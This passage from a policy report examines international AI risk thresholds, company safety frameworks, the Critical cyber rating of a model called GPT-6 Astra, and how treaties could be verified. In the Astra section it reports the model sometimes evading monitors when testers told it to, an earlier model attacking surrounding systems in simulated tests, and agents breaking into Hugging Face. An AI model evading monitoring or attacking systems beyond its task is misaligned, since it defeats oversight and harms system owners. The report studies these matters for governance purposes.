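Both numbers only determine which developers have extra duties, and neither prohibits anything. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds this way. The experts in the survey broadly agreed that nobody should use computation alone to decide whether a model is too dangerous (1.20).

But these numbers become outdated. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that the training computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall to an eighth in two years. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP when SB 53 became law would then take about 1.25 × 10²⁵, and a company could build a model with that ability without reaching California's threshold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Epoch's figure with two others, equivalent to halving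 every 6 and every 7½ months. At those rates, the computation needed would fall to a sixteenth or about a ninth in two years.

These are historical estimates, and some evidence suggests a slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the computation needed fell by a factor of about 44 over six years, or by half every 13 months. At that rate, a little over a quarter of the computation would be enough after two years. But the largest of these models used a millionth of the computation in the EU's threshold, and large models may behave differently. Most of the gain came from better data, which a count of operations does not measure.

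The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold by a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the state's definitions, but the legislature would have to make the change. It is less clear whether thresholds should go up or down. A threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous ability has to come down as methods improve, and will cover more companies as it does. If the aim is to catch only the leading models, the threshold has to go up, and models with the dangerous ability will eventually fall below it.

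Updating the number would not address the growing share of gains that come after pretraining, a model's first round of training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) criticises frontier AI laws for largely assuming that more capable models will come from bigger pretraining runs. California counts the computation used in both pretraining and later training, but not the computation a model uses to answer questions.

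### Measuring the result of training

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss as a measure because it would reflect better methods as well as more computation. Pretraining loss is a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, measured before any later training, so lower is better. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

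OpenAI published the loss, or prediction error, of 13 of its models on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a study for the evaluation group METR, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, new models would have taken four and a half years to reach a limit set 0.1 below the latest model's loss, but at the new rate they would take less than eight months.

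gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation for the change, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the pace may soon drop back. But a limit based on the old trend would still have gone out of date, so anyone who sets one needs a plan for sudden changes, whatever their cause.

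Loss also misses large gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Lorica adds that Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, sees a risk that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes loss as a measure but says companies are hard to compare because scores depend on each company's data and on how its models split up text. An international limit would need a shared test set that no developer had trained on.

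Anterola and colleagues suggest another use for trends. They would not calculate expected deaths from AI that automates AI research, because it has no single path to harm. Instead, a model would cross their threshold if it departed from the established rate of AI progress. If loss were the agreed measure, OpenAI's recent models would probably have crossed such a threshold already, and people would now be arguing about whether gw is right.

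### Two numbers from nuclear treaties

The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. It is a good example of a limit set by a technical body. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and the IAEA's figure allows for material lost in manufacture. A standing group of expert advisers recommended the figure in the 1970s, so states did not have to negotiate it in a treaty.

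Critics have argued since the 1990s that a skilled designer needs much less than 8 kilograms for a bomb. The figure has remained in use partly because its role is limited. Inspectors use it to plan their work so that they would notice the loss of one significant quantity soon enough to raise the alarm. If the figure is too high, inspections are less sensitive than they should be, but diverting 7 kilograms or running a secret bomb programme is still illegal. An expert body could set the scores that trigger extra tests of AI models in the same way, and revise them without reopening a treaty.

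The limit on the size of nuclear tests caused far more trouble. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The number was clear, but each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from shock waves in the ground, and the hard rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried these better than the rock in Nevada. American estimates that did not fully correct for this were too high.

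The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. In 1988 the technology office of the US Congress concluded that the evidence was consistent with Soviet compliance. That year scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol on how to measure yields. The treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after it was signed, though both sides had said they would respect its limit starting in 1976.

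The negotiators of 1974 sensibly accepted that predicting a yield is difficult, and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI limit would need a similar margin for error, and the parties should agree on the method of measurement along with the number. Test scores still vary with the wording of the questions, so two honest governments could get different results and accuse each other of cheating.

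### Firm numbers or judgement?

The best reason to set a firm number is that it can be set before a new model's risk is estimated. A company that waits until afterwards to decide whether the risk is acceptable has every incentive to say yes. Numbers also make it possible to hold different dangers to the same standard, for instance by counting expected deaths from both cyberattacks and engineered diseases. And a limit on risk leaves developers free to find the cheapest way to stay below it.

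But a firm number shifts the temptation to an earlier stage, when the company estimates the risk. The experts in the survey strongly agreed that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44). Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that no one person can control the overall risk estimate. This would make deliberate manipulation harder, but it would not help if all the assessors were sincerely too optimistic, because their errors would multiply.

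The main alternative is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A developer might argue that its model cannot help anyone grow a pathogen, or that filters and checks on users keep such help from people who would misuse it. A reviewer would then look for flaws in each part of the argument. A safety case can include evidence that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, and it doesn't rely on a single figure that could go out of date. However, the developer writes it, and the reviewer needs enough expertise to find the flaws. The tenfold disagreement in the worked example also remains, but it becomes part of the reviewer's judgement, where it is harder for others to see.

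Some rules combine the two. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and justify them. Each developer has to commit to its thresholds in advance, but different developers can choose different ones.

The surveyed experts were neutral (0.00) on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because the estimates are so unreliable. They cared much more that outsiders could verify a threshold (1.56) than that it should be a number (0.62). An international process needs numerical thresholds more than a national regulator does, because arguments are much harder to verify between rivals. A trusted regulator can verify a good argument within its own country, but Beijing has little reason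 to accept an American official's opinion of an American company's safety case.

An international process probably needs numerical thresholds most where a mistake does little harm. If a compute threshold is too low, a company wastes a few weeks testing a harmless model. If the same threshold were used to decide which models are legal, a mistake could prevent the development of a valuable medicine or allow a disaster. Koessler and colleagues similarly think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve.

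Governments could begin before they have good estimates. *AI risk thresholds*, a set of proposals from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, recommended that they agree on interim thresholds described in words and turn them into numbers as the evidence allows. Regulators in radiology and food safety have relied on expert consensus where data were scarce. An interim limit could become permanent, however, if nobody can agree on its replacement. An expiry date would force a review, but it would also give any government that disliked the limit a chance to let it lapse.

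## Why have states and companies not agreed shared thresholds?

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and governments promised to develop shared thresholds. Most of the leading companies published something, but the governments did not. As a result, in December 2026 each developer still largely decides for itself when a model is too dangerous.

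### The promises made in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names most of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.

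In a separate promise at the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU accepted a role in identifying the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists the United States, Britain, India, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria among the participants. The UK government described the promise as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds, and expected proposals within months. China attended the session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

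The companies partly kept their promise. In March 2025, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published safety policies, and several of those policies had appeared only days before the French summit. Zhipu was not one of the 12. Most of the policies also differ a little from what the companies had promised. They describe which model capabilities would lead a company to add safeguards, but seldom state how much risk it would tolerate with those safeguards in place, so readers can learn very little about when it would give up on a model.

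The governments let their promise lapse without announcing it. Before the French summit, Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, said she wanted to "move to concrete actions", and CFG urged the countries to make regular revision of thresholds a permanent task of the summits. The statement issued in Paris in February 2025 contained no thresholds and no plan to set any. The United States and Britain, both among the 27, did not sign it. The New Delhi summit did not return to the subject, and the Paris Declaration of November 2026 promises a common framework for evaluation but sets no limit.

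The idea of shared thresholds probably lapsed because nobody had the job of carrying it out. The Seoul ministers did not name a body to draft the thresholds, the host of the next summit had other priorities, and the US administration changed in January 2025. The EU came closest, but its code of practice lets each developer choose its own thresholds.

### Four frameworks on biological weapons

Biological weapons are good for comparison because nearly every framework covers them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. The other frameworks use different names for similar ideas. The table gives the date of each version because companies revise their frameworks often.

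| Developer and version | Threshold | Who decides | What follows | If rivals do not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: meaningful help for a novice in making a known biological threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Safeguards before release; tighter security during development | May lower its safeguards, under conditions |
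| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making and using such weapons | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | A stricter set of security and misuse protections | Might lower its safeguards, and would press the US government for rules |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help for actors with low or medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | Internal governance bodies | A reviewed safety case before release | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures |
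| Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Concordia AI, July 2025 | A "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk | The developer | Stronger controls above yellow; suspension above red | Written as guidance, so each developer can choose |

The first three thresholds sound alike but may not apply to the same models. A new model that helps a biology student no more than existing chatbots do could still cross OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI compares it with what people had in 2021. A company that compared it with existing chatbots would conclude that it had not crossed the threshold.

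The Shanghai framework is the closest Chinese equivalent. A state-backed laboratory that trains its own models produced it with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. It assesses risk by where people use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do, so the same model could be acceptable in a hospital and unacceptable as a public download. Its suspension rule is as strict as anything in the American frameworks, but the laboratory is not one of China's leading commercial developers, and nothing obliges those companies to adopt the framework.

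Under the clause about rivals, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards only if it confirmed that another developer had released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, announced the change publicly, judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remained more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. The conditions are reasonable for a single company, but they still allow the least careful developer to lead others to weaken their safeguards. If a rival's safeguards deserved a 3 out of 10 and OpenAI's an 8, OpenAI could drop to a 4 and still be more protective than the rival, as long as it judged that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

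In February 2026 Anthropic went further, replacing its promise to hold back models it could not make safe with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. His reasoning fits the assurance game described earlier, in which a developer would hold back if it were confident enough that the others would too. The policy change also suggests that voluntary thresholds are least reliable when competition is strongest, which is when they would matter most.

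The companies have not been converging on a list of dangers either. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, saying society should handle it in other ways. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. For cyberattacks, Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold, only a promise to keep studying them. OpenAI had one, though *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, called the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high, and a model reached the Critical level 16 months later.

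### What happened when GPT-6 Astra crossed the line

Under OpenAI's framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets from a general instruction. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level.

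On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then tightened its security controls, monitored all use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new controls.

Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The two-week stop came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra, so the threshold was only part of the reason for slowing down. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite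 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI did what its framework required, but only on a generous reading. It specified stricter controls, stopped the work that fell short of them, and resumed that work once it complied. But "halt further development" most naturally means stopping all development, and on 18 August some training of Astra was continuing while OpenAI was still putting the new requirements in place. OpenAI also had not published the promised revision of the framework when it first gave a model the Critical rating. The text allows both readings, and only OpenAI had the authority to decide which one applied.

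The greater weakness is in the second half of the rule. The framework describes the Critical capability in some detail, but it only requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and no number or outside standard defines what is sufficient. OpenAI had evidence that Astra was an improvement on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had become harder to monitor and sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Two honest reviewers could weigh these results differently, and the framework would not settle their disagreement.

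OpenAI also makes the decision internally. A safety advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind this process, in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said its own test results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It had tested the models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber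 test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11.

AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The test therefore measured what the models can do, and it provides little evidence of how well OpenAI's protections work for the public. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its release in November, but published its result for GPT-6 Astra almost three months after customers could use that model.

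Another government that thought OpenAI had been too quick would have had few options:

- The European Commission has the strongest legal power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.
- Britain can test a model if the company cooperates, but has no law that would let AISI block a release.
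- California can fine a company that breaks its own published safety framework. The company writes that framework, though, and can change it.
- A country outside these places could ban the service at home. That would do nothing to stop an attacker elsewhere from using the model against its hospitals.

In practice, most governments can respond defensively by fixing their own systems, asking for early access for their security teams, and reading AISI's results. A shared threshold would also have given them an agreement on what OpenAI had to show before release, and to whom.

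### Experiments on an uncertain tipping point

Laboratory experiments point to a deeper reason why common limits fail. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg put students in groups of ten who had to prevent a shared disaster. Each student had 20 chips to contribute, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The students could first announce targets and make pledges, but neither was binding.

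If each student gives 15 chips, each pays €6 and gets €7.50 back from the group's 150 chips. A student who holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95 (the price of the chip minus the €0.05 it would have returned) but loses €15 in the disaster. Students who expect the others to contribute therefore have no reason to cheat.

Now suppose the disaster point could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Holding back one chip still saves a student €0.95, but it raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs that student an expected €0.15. Each student therefore does better by holding back, but the group does worse, because the missing chip costs its ten members about €2 in total.

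The students behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. About eight in ten groups avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, groups contributed so little that disaster was almost certain. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made little difference as long as the students knew the threshold.

In a second study, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the uncertain range. Groups often cooperated when the range was narrow and nearly always failed when it was wide. With the payoffs above, the dividing line is a range of about 16 chips. At that width, one chip changes the chance of disaster by about 6 percentage points, which is worth €0.95.

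For frontier AI the range is very wide, because nobody knows at what level of capability a model would cause a catastrophe, or whether such a level exists. The experiments also suggest that governments can't solve this just by agreeing on a number. Usually nothing happens when a developer goes slightly past a treaty limit. Developers then have the same incentive as players in the uncertain game, unless crossing the limit brings a penalty large and certain enough to deter them as a known threshold for catastrophe would.

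But the students' situation differed from that of AI developers in several ways, some of them encouraging. The students played for modest sums. Governments can watch each other for years and respond, and two large powers are easier to coordinate than ten equal players. If each student had stood to lose more than €95, contributing would have paid even with the widest range. Similarly, a government that fears an AI disaster enough may hold back without knowing exactly where the danger starts. A more precise estimate of that point is unlikely to persuade a government that doubts the danger exists.

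### Six obstacles

Experts can disagree about the evidence on the same model. The security firm Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra before AISI published its results, and Irregular's findings were more mixed. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. Governments could therefore cite either AISI or Irregular, depending on whether they wanted to call the model Critical. The best answer is a shared rule that requires safeguards until tests show that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI used similar reasoning in August, when it acted because it could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold. Such a rule would sometimes delay a harmless model, but that seems acceptable given the scale of the dangers.

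Tests are also noisy. AISI reported that a newer snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it had already tested, did better than the earlier one and became the first model to complete both of the cyber ranges AISI had at the time. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber abilities also fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

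Some of the noise is chance, and repeating the test reduces it. Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it succeeds in at least half of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 45% should fall below the threshold, but in a test of 12 runs it would cross it about 47% of the time. With 100 runs, that falls to about 18%. At $168 a run, 100 runs on Zero Energy would cost around $17,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Building a good test is slower, and Zero Energy took five months. Repetition also doesn't help if a test measures the wrong thing.

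Secrecy is harder to deal with. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI in August but decided not to publish it. There are sound reasons to hide the details of some tests. A published question about growing a pathogen could help someone grow it, and a developer could train its model to do well or badly on a known test. But other countries cannot adopt thresholds that are secret. Governments could publish the threshold and the result while keeping the questions private. OpenAI has tried another partial solution since November by letting outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, work inside the company in a secure environment. This is so far a voluntary pilot, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the rules on publication and disputes.

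Thresholds set companies back commercially, but less than they might fear. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and it delayed some research for weeks. Astra still reached customers within a month of the first warning. The larger worry is losing ground to a rival that doesn't pause. The Decoder reported in 2026 that open-weight models matched the cyber performance of the best closed models from about four months earlier. In 2025, AISI had put that gap at 6 to 10 months, but it cautioned that the newer figure did not show whether open models would match the latest jumps. A company that pauses alone for a month gives up a good part of its lead over free open-weight models, which have weaker safeguards.

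A common threshold is the best answer to that problem, because it would slow everyone at once. Companies increasingly make this argument. On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has also asked governments for harmonised rules on transparency and for public bodies able to test models before release (OpenAI, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). A company that leads the field has an obvious interest in a limit that its rivals must also obey, so the details need scrutiny, but that interest is not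 a reason to reject the idea.

People also tolerate different amounts of risk. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. California's law starts at more than 50 people or $1 billion. A single worldwide figure would override one of these judgements, and probably many others. Governments could avoid most of this argument by agreeing on which abilities are dangerous and what safeguards each requires, while leaving each country free to be stricter. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says AI has "no common measuring stick" and calls for federal agencies to set hazard levels with matching safeguards within six months. It is partly modelled on biosafety levels. Laboratories in many countries use similar levels without a treaty that fixes an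 acceptable number of deaths.

The last obstacle, which worries safety advocates more than companies, is that developers may treat a threshold as permission to go right up to it. If a developer needs extra safeguards at 50% on some test, a model that scores 49% looks officially safe, and engineers have a reason to aim for 49%. Tiers with rising duties, like the yellow and red lines of the Shanghai framework, reduce the problem because the developer has to act well before the limit. So does a standing duty to keep lowering risk, which British nuclear operators have even when the risk is below the intolerable level.

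OpenAI's top threshold looked like a stopping point when models were far from reaching it. When Astra reached it, the company examined its own safeguards and released the model, which may have been the right decision. Countries and companies that agree a shared threshold will need to specify in advance whether a developer must stop there or may continue after a review of its safeguards.

### The campaign for red lines

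Some campaigners would prefer prohibitions. Maria Ressa, now co-chair of the UN Panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions with strong enforcement. More than 200 prominent people signed at the start, including ten Nobel laureates and some staff of the leading AI companies. CeSIA, the French group that later criticised the Paris Declaration, was one of the organisers.

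A ban is easier to explain than an acceptable probability of disaster, and it avoids part of the argument over numbers. A government does not need to estimate expected deaths to agree that no AI system should launch nuclear weapons.

The most common criticism was that the call did not commit its signatories to any particular red line. It gave examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, systems that copy themselves without permission, and mass surveillance, and left the choice to governments. This allowed people with quite different fears to sign it, but postponed the difficult part. A ban on self-copying needs a definition that excludes ordinary backups, and states that practise mass surveillance would resist a ban on it. Another objection is that a prohibition implies permission for everything short of it, which is the licence problem again. The American government's refusal of any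 central control of AI, described earlier, was a more basic obstacle.

Governments have not reached the agreement the campaign asked for, and its deadline is less than four weeks away. The closest the United States and China have come to a shared red line is their 2024 agreement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement came ten months before the campaign began, and it restricts something neither government wanted to do.

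## How could an agreement be checked and enforced?

Foreign inspectors could check some rules on frontier AI today, mainly those about very large data centres that a country has declared. They could not yet confirm what a company did inside a data centre without seeing the company's secrets, though researchers think a few years of serious work would make this possible. Enforcement also depends on other states responding to a proven breach, and the usual forms of pressure work best on countries that rely on foreign markets.

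### One rule, four questions

Suppose a treaty forbids developers to start a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations until they have tested their most capable existing model for dangerous abilities. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break this kind of problem into four parts. An inspector would need to know:

- whether the declared run was the size and kind that the developer reported
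- whether the developer really ran the tests and got the results it reported
- whether any known data centre also did large runs that nobody declared
- whether the country has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips.

The table lists the main methods. Its ratings draw on Baker and colleagues, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which grades 20 mechanisms by readiness.

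| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip records | Who owns the chips and where they should be | Partly usable now; a full registry needs engineering work | Misses chips sold before the records began, or smuggled |
| Satellite images and power data | That a large data centre exists and is busy | Usable now | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
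| On-site inspection | How many chips there are, and whether they are switched off | Usable now | Exposes secrets; inspectors cannot watch everything |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Only works on chips set up to answer |
| Devices near the chips | Whether declared work explains all the activity | Months to years of development | Nobody has tested them against a determined state |
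| Features on the chips | What the chips computed | Years of development, then years to spread | Rivals must trust the chip's maker |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Usable now | Depends on a few people's courage |

### Finding the chips

An inspector would start with the government's declaration of its large data centres, their chips and every run above the limit. The inspector could then use chip records to check whether the declaration is complete. Such records are feasible because few companies make the essential parts. For example, only three produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

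Existing records already show who owns most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to around a million, which is still enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch had identified the buildings that held only 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for large sites.

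Satellites can find many of those data centres. They reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips need, because a site that size has large, distinctive cooling equipment. In one small study, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The evidence is limited, but the physical reason is convincing. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

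Electricity records also help identify data centres, because a data centre draws steady power day and night, while most offices use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and power use alone doesn't show whether a data centre is training AI or running a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise a false alarm.

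Satellites are more useful for checking the sample rule than they might seem, because the sites they would probably miss are too small to reach 10²⁶ operations quickly. At the earlier example's speed of a million billion operations a second per chip, about the H100's peak, a site with 1,000 chips would need more than three years. A site with 10,000 chips would need about four months, and one with 100,000 would need 12 days. Real runs would take longer. But the estimate of what satellites would miss assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state could conceal a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, so inspectors could not rule that out.

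### Looking inside a data centre

Inspectors who visit a site can count the chips, check their type and confirm that particular machines are off, all without new technology. It is much harder to confirm that running machines are not doing anything forbidden. Occasional visits would also come too late, since 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in less than two weeks.

Inspectors would therefore need continuous measurements, which they could check much as an auditor checks accounts. Suppose a declared data centre has 50,000 chips. At the speed above, they can do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a month. If the declared work explains only 70% of that, the unexplained 30% adds up to more than 10²⁶ operations in three months, enough for a secret run above the limit. Even if all the work seemed to be explained, a 5% error in the measurements could let a developer hide a run of that size over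 about 15 months.

Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could take the measurements by adding sensors and network taps to existing data centres. The sensors would record things like power use, and the taps would record the data that passes between chips. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months of focused effort to design, build and install, because they can use older, simpler electronics that both sides can examine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a version that records traffic on the link between a cluster and the outside world. It would supply raw evidence about a known site but would not help find a hidden one.

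Building checks into the chips would give the most detailed evidence but take the longest. The H100 chip already counts its own operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner who wanted to cheat could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that developing a secure version would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to use it. China would also have to believe that an American chip contained no backdoor. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can examine the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

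Whistleblowing and interviews need none of this equipment. A treaty could give staff a confidential channel to an international body and protect those who use it. If 200 people know about a secret run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. In practice, colleagues' decisions are not independent, because they share loyalties and fears. Soviet scientists worked on banned biological weapons for more than 15 years before a senior one, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Baker and colleagues rate these methods as easy to set up but uncertain in effect.

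### Why inspection can defeat itself

A state that is keeping its promises may still refuse inspectors, because they could learn things that help an enemy. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, since a state could dispel that fear by opening its territory. An agreement needs enough inspection to expose cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

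A simplified version of their model, with illustrative numbers, shows how this happens. A secret weapons programme costs a state 1 each year and has a 20% chance of succeeding that year. Success would be worth 30, so a year of cheating is worth 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5 on average. The deal is worth 10 to the state, but the state loses the deal if the programme succeeds or if others detect the programme first.

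If satellites and spies have a 20% chance of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded, the state loses the deal with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. The expected loss is 3.6, so cheating is worthwhile. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 50%, the expected loss is 6 and cheating is no longer worthwhile. But the inspectors may also discover weaknesses in the state's defences. If its rival could gain 8 by exploiting these and values the deal at only 6, the rival will break the deal, so the agreement fails with or without inspectors.

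Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three cases that together account for almost 40% of all the world's arming in the past two centuries:

- After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.
- Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to make sure that Germany remained weaker, while Britain feared that they would expose its own military weaknesses. The most successful limits covered large warships, which spies could count.
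- During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. They accepted inspectors in the rare cases where the risk to their secrets seemed fairly small.

Other countries can see the largest data centres without permission, just as they can see warships. The work inside is harder to check than most weapons, because someone who gains access to a model's parameters can copy the whole model, while an inspector who studies a missile cannot carry it home. Domestic inspectors create less of this risk, but a rival has less reason to believe them.

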